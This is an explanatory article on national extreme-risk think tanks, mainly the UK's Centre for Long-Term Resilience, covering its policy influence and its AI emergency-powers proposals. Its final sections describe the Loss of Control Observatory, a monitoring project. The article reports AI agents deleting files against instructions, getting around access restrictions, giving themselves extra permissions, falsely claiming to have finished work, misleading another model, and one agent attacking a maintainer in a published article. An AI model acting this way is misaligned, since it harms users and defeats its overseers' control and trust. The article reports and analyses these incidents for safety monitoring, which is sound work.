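# National think tanks on existential and emerging risks, and how they coordinate across borders

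## What national think tanks on extreme risks do

A national think tank on extreme risks is a policy organisation that tries to get one country's ministers, officials and parliament to prepare for disasters that are unlikely in any given year but would do enormous harm, such as an engineered pandemic or a major accident involving advanced AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) works from Whitehall, London's government district, and advises the British government on AI, biological threats and risk management. Pour Demain, which has offices in Bern and Brussels, advises Swiss and European policymakers on AI and biosecurity.

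Such groups are small. Founders Pledge's donor profile *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* put that organisation's team at nine in 2023. Other organisations work on the same risks but address diplomats, international bodies or several governments at once. The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear. RegHorizon's *David Marti*, a biography of Pour Demain's AI policy lead, describes Pour Demain as a Swiss think tank, while Weblaw's biography of the same name describes it as a European one.

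### Extreme, existential and emerging risks

CLTR defines extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach. Its standard example is a pandemic, either natural or engineered with the help of AI. Nuclear war and extreme climate change also fit the definition, but CLTR does not currently work on them. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), CLTR's first large set of proposals, explained that CLTR focuses on biosecurity and AI because they get much less attention in policy circles.

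Within extreme risks, the same authors distinguish global catastrophic risks from existential ones. A global catastrophe causes great loss of life or value across the world, and many researchers set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the human population. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An engineered pathogen that left no survivors would be a clear example. Covid-19 killed well under one per cent of the world's people, so it falls far short of both, although CLTR uses it to show what extreme risks can do.

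*Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to a parliamentary inquiry by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that any response to an existential catastrophe has to come before the event, because nobody recovers from one. Governments cannot learn from one such catastrophe how to handle the next, as they can with floods. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. That figure is a personal judgement, since there is no past frequency to measure. The case for better pandemic planning does not depend on it, because the possibility of another pandemic like Covid-19 is reason enough.

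Parliamentarians use the vocabulary more loosely. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found no single accepted definition of extreme risk and used a broad one that includes national and regional disasters as well as global ones. It also noted that some extreme risks build slowly, such as bacterial resistance to antibiotics.

An emerging risk comes from a new or fast-changing technology for which there are still few rules and little experience. One example is DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order. Vaccine researchers depend on it, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus, so Ord and colleagues asked the government to ensure that all DNA synthesis is screened for dangerous pathogens. Emerging risks are not always extreme (most fraud with cloned voices is not), and an extreme risk can be very old, like pandemic influenza.

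### Think tanks and their neighbours

A think tank studies policy problems and presents proposals to decision-makers, but it has no formal power. The European technology think tank interface lists activities that include published analyses, expert discussions, parliamentary hearings, briefings for politicians and public criticism of decisions it considers bad.

Campaign groups work mainly on public opinion and political pressure. PauseAI Deutschland, in *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), counted about 90 people at its rally by the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November 2026, the day before the German government's digital summit. The demonstrators wanted Germany to start negotiations on an international AI agreement. Seeking policy change through public campaigning is an outsider strategy. An insider strategy means advising officials directly and earning their trust, which can give a group access that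 protesters don't get. CLTR strongly favours the insider strategy and describes its staff as "extra hands" for government.

University centres mainly produce research, and their staff are held to academic publication standards, though many also advise governments. Government institutes are part of the state. For example, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, work for ministers and cannot lobby them from outside.

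People often move between think tanks, universities and government. When *Future Proof* came out, Ord held a post at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who ran CLTR, were both affiliates of the Cambridge centre and had worked in government. Mercer had been in the international development department and Dannreuther in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments.

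### Why governments neglect rare disasters

Part of the explanation is that a disaster the country should expect eventually is unlikely to happen under any given government. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, its chance of happening within a five-year parliament is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵), rising to about 63 per cent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Lord Harris, chair of the National Preparedness Commission, told the House of Lords committee that democracies struggle with risks that ministers can dismiss as "not in my term of office". David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, of a Cambridge University centre that studies how to communicate risk, added that preparing can also hurt a government politically, because voters may see the money as wasted if nothing happens.

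Budget rules have the same effect. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, asks officials to discount future benefits into today's money, so a benefit B that arrives in t years counts as B / (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the yearly discount rate. At an illustrative rate of 3 per cent, £100 million of damage avoided fifty years from now counts as only about £23 million today. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that this method does not suit insurance against rare shocks. The committee also cited research finding that spending to reduce disaster risk saves about four times its cost on average. Engineered pandemics and AI accidents have no comparable record of losses, so the ratio is suggestive at best for the risks that CLTR and Pour Demain work on.

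CLTR says it was founded because immediate political problems constantly draw policymakers away from long-term ones. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, found the same problem in New Zealand, where departments are busy with daily operations and each regards its own risks as important. They argued that nobody can set priorities among all these risks unless someone looks at them together. They also wrote that many threats that cut across departments have no person or organisation accountable for them.

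British civil servants compile the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified list that held about 130 risks in 2019. They score each risk from one to five for likelihood and for impact, and each step up the scale means a tenfold increase. A lead government department then has to plan for each risk, but in 2021 the central team that ran the process had no power to audit those plans. The government had ranked a pandemic among its most serious security risks for a decade before Covid-19, yet the country was still unprepared when one came. So a group that only gets a risk onto an official list may have changed very little.

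Who should lead on emergencies that hit the whole country remains in dispute. In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for these emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. Ministers rejected this (Civil Service World, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). The UK Government (2025) argued that the department that handles a subject every day has the best knowledge and contacts, so it kept the model for catastrophic risks but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside it. A health ministry knows about viruses but does not run schools, prisons or ports, so the two sides disagree about whether expertise or authority is scarcer in a crisis.

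Creating a minister for resilience may not help either. Letwin expected the Treasury to underfund the post for the same reasons it underfunds everyone else who plans for emergencies that are not currently happening. The Lords committee instead proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience to audit the government's plans. Outside groups do a weaker version of that job, because they can keep asking about a risk after ministers change but cannot demand to see the plans.

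### The tools

A think tank of this kind has a fairly standard set of methods.

- A costed proposal names a measure and its price, so that officials can carry it into a budget negotiation. Ord and colleagues put a government "red team", a group that attacks plans in order to find their weak points, at £800,000 a year. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute presented the whole report as a costed roadmap for the coming spending review, the exercise in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets.
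- Private briefings let staff explain a risk to ministers or officials and answer questions candidly. Founders Pledge puts advice to senior officials first in its list of CLTR's activities. Few such meetings leave a public trace.
- Consultation responses go to a government or to the European Commission when it asks for comments on a plan. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used one to propose a European network of biofoundries, automated laboratories for engineering biology, as part of the EU's strategy on vaccines and other medical defences.
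- Evidence to parliament can be written or spoken. The Lords committee received 99 written submissions and questioned 85 witnesses. One of them was Cassidy Nelson, an Oxford biosecurity researcher who also sat on CLTR's board.
- Drafting help means commenting on an official document, or suggesting text for it, before publication. Founders Pledge reports that CLTR assisted the Cabinet Office with the 2023 revision of Britain's biological security strategy.
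- Exercises put officials through an imaginary crisis to see where the plans break. The British government runs a large national one each year, and outside groups can supply scenarios or press for harder ones.
- Secondments place outside specialists in a government office for a fixed period. Ord and colleagues proposed to spend £1.5 million a year on a British counterpart to TechCongress, an American programme that puts technologists to work in Congress.

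Newspaper articles belong on the list as well, though for a group with an insider strategy they mostly support the private work.

All of this makes it hard to tell how much of a policy change is due to one organisation. Founders Pledge counts among CLTR's successes that the National Security Risk Assessment now covers risks up to five years ahead instead of two. CLTR may well have helped, but the Lords committee had criticised the assessment's handling of long-term risks in 2021, and the UK Government traces some of its later changes to a Royal Academy of Engineering review from the same year. Founders Pledge also recommends CLTR to donors, so its list is not neutral. Better evidence would be an official naming the group as the source of an idea, or the adoption of a proposal that no one else had made.

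### Which powers sit at which level

A good proposal sent to the wrong institution goes nowhere, so these groups need to know who can do what.

National governments hold the powers that matter most once a disaster has begun. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations and requires the emergency services and local councils to assess risks and write plans. The government also decides what goes into the National Risk Register, the public version of its classified risk assessment. Since 2025, it has covered slow-building problems separately in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. National governments also set the budgets needed for stockpiles of protective equipment, laboratory networks and teams of AI specialists in ministries.

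The European Union's strength is setting rules for products sold in its single market. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) lists a better-functioning internal market among the aims of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and a Code of Practice sets out how they can meet them. The rules for these models began to apply in August 2025 (Chatham House, *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025). They bind American and Chinese developers who sell in Europe, which no Swiss or Spanish law could do on the same scale. But the EU cannot declare a state of emergency in a member country or write its defence budget. Britain and Switzerland are not members, so their governments have no vote on EU rules, although their companies must follow them when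 they sell in the EU.

International bodies work through treaties, which bind only the states that join. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors to check compliance. Its member states meet in Geneva to discuss how to strengthen it, and outside groups hold side events at these meetings. *A Call to Action* (2025), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), announced one such event on the risks that arise where AI and the life sciences overlap.

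An engineered pandemic would involve all three levels. The treaty forbids the weapon, EU rules could require companies to screen orders for DNA, and national ministries would have to detect the outbreak and treat the sick. Groups in several capitals therefore study the same threat, and they may spend scarce specialist time on work that only one of them needed to do. Some try to avoid this. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, presented its proposals on medical defences as a complement to those of Pour Demain and two other organisations. Similar work can still be useful, because a member of the Swiss parliament who wants to change Swiss law needs an analysis of Swiss law, even if good reports on the same danger already exist in London.

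## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and British risk planning, 2021 to 2023

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded CLTR to connect policymakers with academics who study long-term problems. Mercer trained as a lawyer. His biography at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists a senior job at a London public affairs consultancy, then work at the Department for International Development as a speechwriter, policy adviser and head of external affairs. Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments. According to her biography at the same centre, she also co-founded HIPE, a group inside government that helps civil servants have more impact in their careers.

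The academics came mainly from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre. *Future Proof* had eleven authors, ten of whom held posts or affiliations at one of the two. The eleventh, Jade Leung, was then a policy adviser at the AI company OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board with Cassidy Nelson.

### What "Future Proof" asked for

Ord and colleagues published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021, when ministers were still dealing with Covid-19 and preparing a spending review. They wanted the government to act within twelve months. They also rated how much attention it was already paying to each subject, and biosecurity came out worst. These are the proposals to which Ord and colleagues attached a price:

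| Area | Proposal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | "Three lines of defence" with a Chief Risk Officer | £8.3 million a year |
| Risk management | A government red team | £0.8 million a year |
| Risk management | A Defence Software Safety Authority | £5 million a year |
| AI | Monitoring of progress in AI research | £0.6 million a year |
| AI | A British version of TechCongress | £1.5 million a year |
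| AI | Stress tests of computer and AI systems throughout their lives | £0.2 million a year |
| Biosecurity | One body responsible for all biological threats | £1 million a year |
| Biosecurity | A Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer | £1 million a year |
| Biosecurity | A prize for clinical metagenomics | £3 million, once |
| Research | Free computing power for AI safety and other socially useful work | £35 million a year |

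The yearly items add up to about £53 million, and computing power makes up roughly two thirds of that.

The most elaborate proposal concerned who checks the government's plans. Companies, especially in finance, often divide risk management into three lines of defence. The first is the people who handle a risk every day, which in government would mean the departments. The second is a separate team, led by a Chief Risk Officer, that oversees them and can demand better plans. The third is an independent body that audits the whole system. In *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*, Ord (2021) proposed eight new units of two to six civil servants inside departments and an independent institute with a staff of 13. About half of the money would pay for these people, and the rest would give the Chief Risk Officer a fund for the first improvements.

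Ord argued that the existing system relied too heavily on recent events. Officials added volcanic ash to the national risk assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s showed the danger.

The biosecurity prize was for software that could make metagenomic sequencing useful to doctors. In this method, a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with a database of known pathogens, for about £100. Ord and colleagues wrote that in early 2020 the method would have shown doctors a new virus resembling SARS. They also wanted the government to regulate DNA screening if companies' voluntary efforts fell short.

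Two of the AI proposals dealt with defence. CLTR wanted a credible British commitment to keep AI out of the systems that command, control and communicate with nuclear forces. It also wanted the Ministry of Defence to replace its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No weapon at the time came close to meeting that definition, so it was of little use in negotiations about existing weapons.

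Ord and colleagues made other proposals that had no price attached. They asked the Treasury to lower its discount rate, then 3.5 per cent, and urged greater caution about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The Future of Humanity Institute listed the call for caution among the main recommendations when it announced the report.

### How to test a claim of influence

Founders Pledge credits CLTR with contributing to three policy changes: a longer horizon for the National Security Risk Assessment and a new exercise on long-term risks; the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy; and the 2023 Biological Security Strategy.

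One way to judge whether a group influenced a government decision is to compare its texts with the government's, although a phrase that five groups were using is weak evidence that any one of them had influence. Dates also help, because a group cannot have caused a decision that ministers announced before the group proposed it, though it may still have shaped how officials carried the decision out. Officials can say whom they listened to, but they may name many contributors out of politeness or present an idea as their own.

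The hardest part is working out what would have happened anyway. A group's contribution can be written as

P(policy | the group acts) − P(policy | the group does not act),

and nobody ever observes the second term. Suppose officials had an 80 per cent chance of adopting a measure without CLTR and a 90 per cent chance with it. CLTR then added ten percentage points, even if its exact wording ended up in the policy. The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters who else was asking for the same thing. The more pressure there was from elsewhere, the higher the second term is likely to be.

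### The five-year horizon

For the 2019 assessment, officials considered risks that could plausibly occur within two years. The UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes an original version with a longer horizon, which looked 20 years ahead and set priorities for the next five.

Ord and colleagues complained in CLTR's report *Future Proof* that future risks and low-probability risks tended to drop out of the assessment. They did not propose how many years ahead it should look. They noted that an outside review of the method was already under way. The Cabinet Office had commissioned it from the Royal Academy of Engineering in January 2021, five months before the report was published.

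In *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering explained that a short time horizon may leave too little time to build defences, but a very long one can make it unclear who should act. It recommended reviewing risks at different speeds depending on how fast they change, and assessing chronic (slow-building) risks separately from acute (sudden) ones, in a linked process.

In its December 2021 report, the House of Lords committee wanted a five-year horizon for the whole assessment, plus a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most serious ones. On 7 February 2022, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022), in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*, asked for a horizon "well beyond two years". They cited the Lords committee's criticism in support of their own in the full text, which was also published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk,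 the Cambridge centre that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran.

Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, published the government's Resilience Framework on 19 December 2022. His *2022 Statement on the Publication of Resilience Framework* (Dowden, 2022) traced it to a commitment in the Integrated Review, the government's March 2021 review of security, defence and foreign policy. In the framework, the UK Government said that it assessed most risks over a two-year horizon and would look to assess some over five years "where appropriate". It also promised to handle acute and chronic risks more separately. Founders Pledge's description of a move "from 2 to 5 years" is therefore broader than ministers promised in 2022, although officials later went further. Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* reports that the public register now uses five years for accidents and natural hazards and two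 for malicious risks such as terrorism.

Judging by the wording, the five-year figure most likely came from the Lords committee, and the split between acute and chronic risks from the engineers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* welcomed the longer horizon but called for an even longer one, of 15 to 25 years, for chronic catastrophic and existential risks, perhaps in a separate register.

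Official statements also give most of the credit to others. In the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers credited the academy's review and said that several hundred people had contributed to the wider work. They also said they had independently identified many of the improvements the Lords committee proposed, through internal exercises and other reports, including the National Audit Office's study of preparations for Covid-19. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* also says the academy's review, led by Sheffield's Joan Cordiner, fed into the 2023 assessment. But the government did take notice of CLTR's circle. In July 2021 the minister Penny Mordaunt said that the government needed to follow the work of organisations like Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

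CLTR may also have had some influence through the Lords. Nelson gave evidence to the committee, and Jess Whittlestone, who contributed to *Future Proof*, co-wrote the Cambridge centre's submission. However, officials had begun to reconsider the method before CLTR published anything on this scale, and two larger institutions were pushing for the same change. CLTR probably strengthened the case, but officials would likely have lengthened the horizon somewhat without it.

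The Chief Risk Officer was the change CLTR had designed in most detail, and the Lords committee wanted one too. In March 2022 ministers put off a decision, saying they would wait for the results of a review of crisis capabilities and of the Covid-19 inquiry. In the framework they created a Head of Resilience instead, who guides departments and tests their planning but leaves them in charge of their own risks. CLTR objected that the government still did not separate the people who own a risk from those who oversee and audit them.

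### The Ministry of Defence's AI strategy

The evidence for CLTR is better here. The ministry published its strategy on 15 June 2022. A week later, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues reported in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that they had commented on parts of the strategy's earlier drafts and had been working with the ministry on ways to reduce the risks of military AI. Whittlestone had moved to CLTR by then. Her co-authors came from the Cambridge centre and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with roots in Oxford.

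They listed several commitments that they said reflected their recommendations. The most distinctive is in the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), where the UK Ministry of Defence promises to keep a broad view of threats, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". This wording is much closer to that of CLTR and its academic partners than to the usual language of defence planning. However, the government had already said in its 2021 National AI Strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk from advanced AI with misaligned goals.

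The nuclear commitment matches the recommendation less closely. *Future Proof* had recommended keeping AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. The ministry instead promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That would allow AI to process data from warning sensors, for example, as long as politicians kept control of the weapons. The promise was closer to the request of an American commission on AI, which had asked the US government to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

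CLTR's request on autonomous weapons was not met, at least for some time. *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* reproduces the committee's later conclusion that Britain still had no operational definition of such weapons and that this made it harder to take part in international talks.

Many other people contributed to the ministry's policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which accompanied the strategy, set out ethical principles that the ministry had developed with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. They had consulted more than 100 experts over more than 18 months, so this work started before *Future Proof* came out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) credited the ministry's ethics panel, made up of specialists in computing, AI ethics and military ethics, with advising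 on the strategy and playing an important role in writing the principles.

Commenting on drafts is stronger evidence of influence than a similar-sounding proposal, because it shows that the group reached the people writing the text. However, the account comes from the group itself, and an official's confirmation would be stronger evidence. CLTR and its partners plausibly got the reference to existential risk into the text, or helped keep it there. There is much less reason to think that the ministry would have had no AI strategy or safety principles without them.

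Whittlestone and colleagues also asked how the ministry would put its strategy into practice, including how it would adapt its existing safety rules to AI systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict, and how it would reconcile caution with its wish to deploy AI quickly. They proposed three lines of defence here too, and an advisory panel on extreme risks. By 2025 the ministry had a directive on dependable AI, senior officers responsible for the subject, and an ethics panel that had met ten times.

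### The Biological Security Strategy

The government decided to write a new biological security strategy before *Future Proof* was published. In December 2020 parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy called for a national centre for biosecurity. In their March 2021 reply, ministers did not accept the proposal but agreed that Britain needed a lasting approach to biological threats. They had also announced a review of the existing 2018 strategy. In December 2021 the Lords committee called the failure to implement that strategy a significant gap in the country's preparations. The government replied in March 2022 that it was already working on a new version and promised to publish it that year, but it did not appear until 2023.

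Ministers would almost certainly have produced a new strategy without CLTR, because a pandemic was under way and two committees were asking for action. Any influence CLTR had must therefore be in the strategy's contents. Founders Pledge says that the strategy included CLTR's recommendations and "relied on CLTR's expertise and network", but this is hard to check because it does not name the recommendations.

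Even a close match would not show whose ideas they were. *IR Call for Evidence*, a submission to the Integrated Review, had already recommended a Biosecurity Leadership Council, a liaison officer between scientists and the security services, and regulation of machines that make DNA. *Future Proof* repeated all three recommendations. Nelson and her Oxford colleague Gregory Lewis had also proposed a national institute for biological security in a 2020 working paper, before contributing to the CLTR report. Pauline Neville-Jones, who sat on the parliamentary joint committee that had asked for a biosecurity centre, later endorsed *Future Proof*.

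Part of CLTR's role therefore seems to have been to pass other people's research on to officials. That can matter a great deal if the officials would never have read the original papers, but less if the researchers already had good access to government, as several of these did. The civil servants who drafted the strategy are best placed to say which was the case.

### From the framework to the Chronic Risks Analysis

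The UK Government took longer to develop the new exercise on long-term risks than to change the time horizon. In December 2023, a year after the framework, it was still working on how to define a chronic risk. A February 2024 update to its *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022) described chronic risks as lasting problems that gradually wear down the economy, society or national security. It gave antimicrobial resistance, climate change and AI as examples.

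The Chronic Risks Analysis followed in 2025. The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan that July included further work on understanding chronic risks, and the plan's progress report (UK Government, 2026) returned to longer-term challenges. This partly meets CLTR's 2022 request for a separate register with a longer horizon, and it fits the recommendations in the engineers' review.

Listing AI as a chronic risk has a drawback for emergency planning, because although AI may well change the economy gradually, an accident in which people lose control of an AI system could happen in hours. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's AI risk register covered loss of control, as Parallel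 Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. He did not promise to add the scenario to the national register, the one local emergency planners use.

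## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and AI emergencies, 2025 and 2026

By the time Jarvis gave that answer, CLTR wanted much more than a new entry in a register. In September 2025 it had published a report on AI emergencies by Tommy Shaffer Shane, its director of AI policy, who argued that British ministers lacked the legal powers to respond if AI played a part in a terrorist attack or disrupted critical infrastructure.

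### The powers ministers lacked

Britain has no law written specifically for AI. It regulates AI through existing laws in each field and non-binding principles, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. For the most advanced models, the government relies heavily on voluntary commitments from companies. CLTR called these safeguards "imperfect and fragile", according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

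CLTR wanted ministers to have emergency powers to make AI companies hand over information, direct what the companies do, and restrict access to a model if necessary. Companies would also have to report serious security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. The report made 34 proposals, according to TIME, which saw it before publication.

If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) began to interfere with hospital computers, officials would need to know which model it ran on and whether the same thing was happening elsewhere. Perhaps only the developer would have those records. Officials might then want the developer to cut off one customer or suspend the model altogether, but without a legal power they could only ask. Shaffer Shane told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything".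 The Civil Contingencies Act dates from 2004, and Shaffer Shane doubted that laws 20 or 50 years old would suit this technology.

CLTR modelled the scheme on Britain's approach to biological security. The government would get early information about threats from advanced AI, and the government and the companies would both manage known threats. They would test their readiness together, and ministers would use the emergency powers only in an acute incident. CLTR also wanted a national AI security strategy to match the biological one.

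The proposals were a deliberate alternative to regulating the models themselves, as the EU does. Shaffer Shane said emergency preparedness meant "accepting that you're not going to have those types of interventions" and therefore expecting more dangerous models in wider use than anyone would like. Leaving out such regulation made the plan more acceptable to a government that wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington.

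However, a British order to restrict access might be hard to enforce outside Britain, because most of the leading developers are American. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later acknowledged in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that openly distributed models make it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has proposed that countries develop matching off switches together, according to the House of Lords Library.

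CLTR hoped the government's long-promised AI bill would include its proposals, but ministers kept delaying the bill. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs she was considering specific areas where the government might need to act "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

### How the Loss of Control Observatory works

Emergency powers are of little use if officials learn about an incident too late. Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news stories, which can take weeks to appear and tend to leave out technical failures in which nobody dies. Under the EU's AI Act, companies have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the Loss of Control Observatory, a CLTR monitoring project intended to identify incidents faster. AISI funded its prototype.

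The Observatory looks for signs of scheming, which CLTR defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the system's users or developers intended. CLTR also counts behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop, and calls it "scheming-related". The numbers below therefore cover a much wider range of behaviour than scheming in the strict sense.

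The evidence comes from conversations with AI systems that people posted on X. CLTR processed posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 in four steps.

1. A program collected posts that mentioned AI together with either a word linked to scheming or an expression of shock or fear. Each post also had to contain an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant. CLTR instructed it to keep doubtful cases, and 183,420 posts remained.
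3. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour is a likelier explanation than an ordinary mistake. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. This left 698 separate incidents.

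CLTR's summary calls the 183,420 posts transcripts, which makes them sound like stronger evidence than they are. The posts had passed a deliberately generous filter, and fewer than one in 200 reached the threshold.

People did not review most of the 698 incidents individually. The researchers read the highest-scoring ones and those that showed behaviour of particular interest, and they sometimes looked into the background. For the rest they relied on the model, after testing it on 52 posts that two human experts had also scored. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

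κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of posts to which one rater gave score i and the other gave score j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. The square makes large disagreements count for more. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined score was 0.77.

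That is a good result, but it probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is. CLTR chose it as the best of nine on the same 52 posts, and the average of two experts' scores varies less than either expert's alone, so it is easier to match. The team had also picked the posts to include examples of each behaviour, although real incidents are rare in the full collection. If the model gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in a thousand, it would add about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895.

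### What the Observatory found

Most of the incidents were minor or came with incomplete evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counted, and another 152 scored 6. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. In the only case that scored 8, an agent published an article attacking the volunteer maintainer of a software project after he rejected its contribution.

Many other reports concerned AI coding agents. Some deleted files or changed live systems after users had told them not to, while others got around access restrictions. Several claimed to have finished work they had not done, and a few kept up such a deception for hours or months. Users could often repair the damage from backups, but some lost data permanently, and one incident involved a large financial loss.

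Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incident. They also found no examples of models deliberately doing badly on a test or pretending to share the developers' aims during training, two behaviours that laboratory researchers worry about. Ordinary users would be unlikely to see either, since both occur in tests or training. But the Observatory found real-world examples of behaviour previously reported mainly in experiments, such as agents giving themselves extra permissions or misleading another AI model to get a task done. Critics had complained that those experiments were artificial, so the real-world examples were useful evidence even without the trend.

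The trend attracted more attention. CLTR counted 65 incidents in the first month of the period and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise.

### Whether the rise is real

The number of incidents the Observatory counts depends on three things:

incidents counted = tasks given to AI × share that go wrong in this way × share of those that someone posts and the software detects

If AI systems are becoming less obedient, the second term is rising. But CLTR can observe only the product of the three terms, which could also increase because of a rise in either of the other two.

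CLTR's strongest answer is to the objection that incidents rose because people were posting more. The number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold over the same period, and the number that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If incidents had only kept pace with the first group, they would have risen from 65 to about 111 instead of 319. A constant error rate in the scoring model would not explain the gap either, since false reports should also have risen about 1.7-fold. However, people may have become better at posting convincing evidence, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept could explain part of the rise.

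CLTR cannot tell how much of the rise in incidents comes from growth in use. OpenClaw, a free framework for running AI agents, came out in November 2025, and the large developers released a series of more autonomous models in the following months. If people gave agents five times as many tasks, a fivefold rise in incidents would mean that the systems were behaving no worse than before. CLTR says it would need to know how many interactions went well, and AI companies hold most of that information. Its statistical tests all but rule out chance as the reason for the rise, but they cannot separate greater use from worse behaviour. The distinction matters less to emergency planners, who have to deal with the total number of incidents whatever the cause.

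Another weakness is that the Observatory relies on one platform, X. Many X users work in technology, so coding agents are probably overrepresented and AI in hospitals or schools underrepresented. CLTR replies that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, because many people never report what they see and employers often forbid staff to share transcripts. This is convincing about the number, but the trend could still reflect changes in who uses X and what they post about. CLTR proposes adding Reddit and GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

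CLTR also cannot verify most of the reports. A link to a shared chat is hard to fake, but a screenshot is easy to edit, and users may leave out the instructions that led to the behaviour. The scoring model therefore gives lower scores to jokes, advertising and posts with unclear context, and CLTR instructs it to choose the lower score when in doubt. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the result to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A sudden cluster of those reports is worth investigating even though not every one can be verified.

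Even a genuine transcript may not show scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may have misunderstood its instructions. CLTR tells the scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but concedes that the most harmful incidents in its collection could be failures of competence. It also warns against taking a model's written reasoning at face value, since this does not always reflect what produced the answer.

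The later figures make the trend look less steady. According to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, 94 per cent more than in June, and had recorded 1,664 in total by August. The July increase implies about 158 incidents in June.

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
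| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | about 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

A news report carried by AInauten, *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds*, called the July figure a new high. That may be true of calendar months, but the daily rate was about the same as in late winter. There were clearly more incidents than in autumn 2025, but if CLTR counted the same way throughout, the number fell by about half between March and June and then recovered.

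The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, adds that the Observatory saw deception and misalignment getting worse. A change in the severity of incidents would matter more than a change in their number, but is harder to establish from screenshots.

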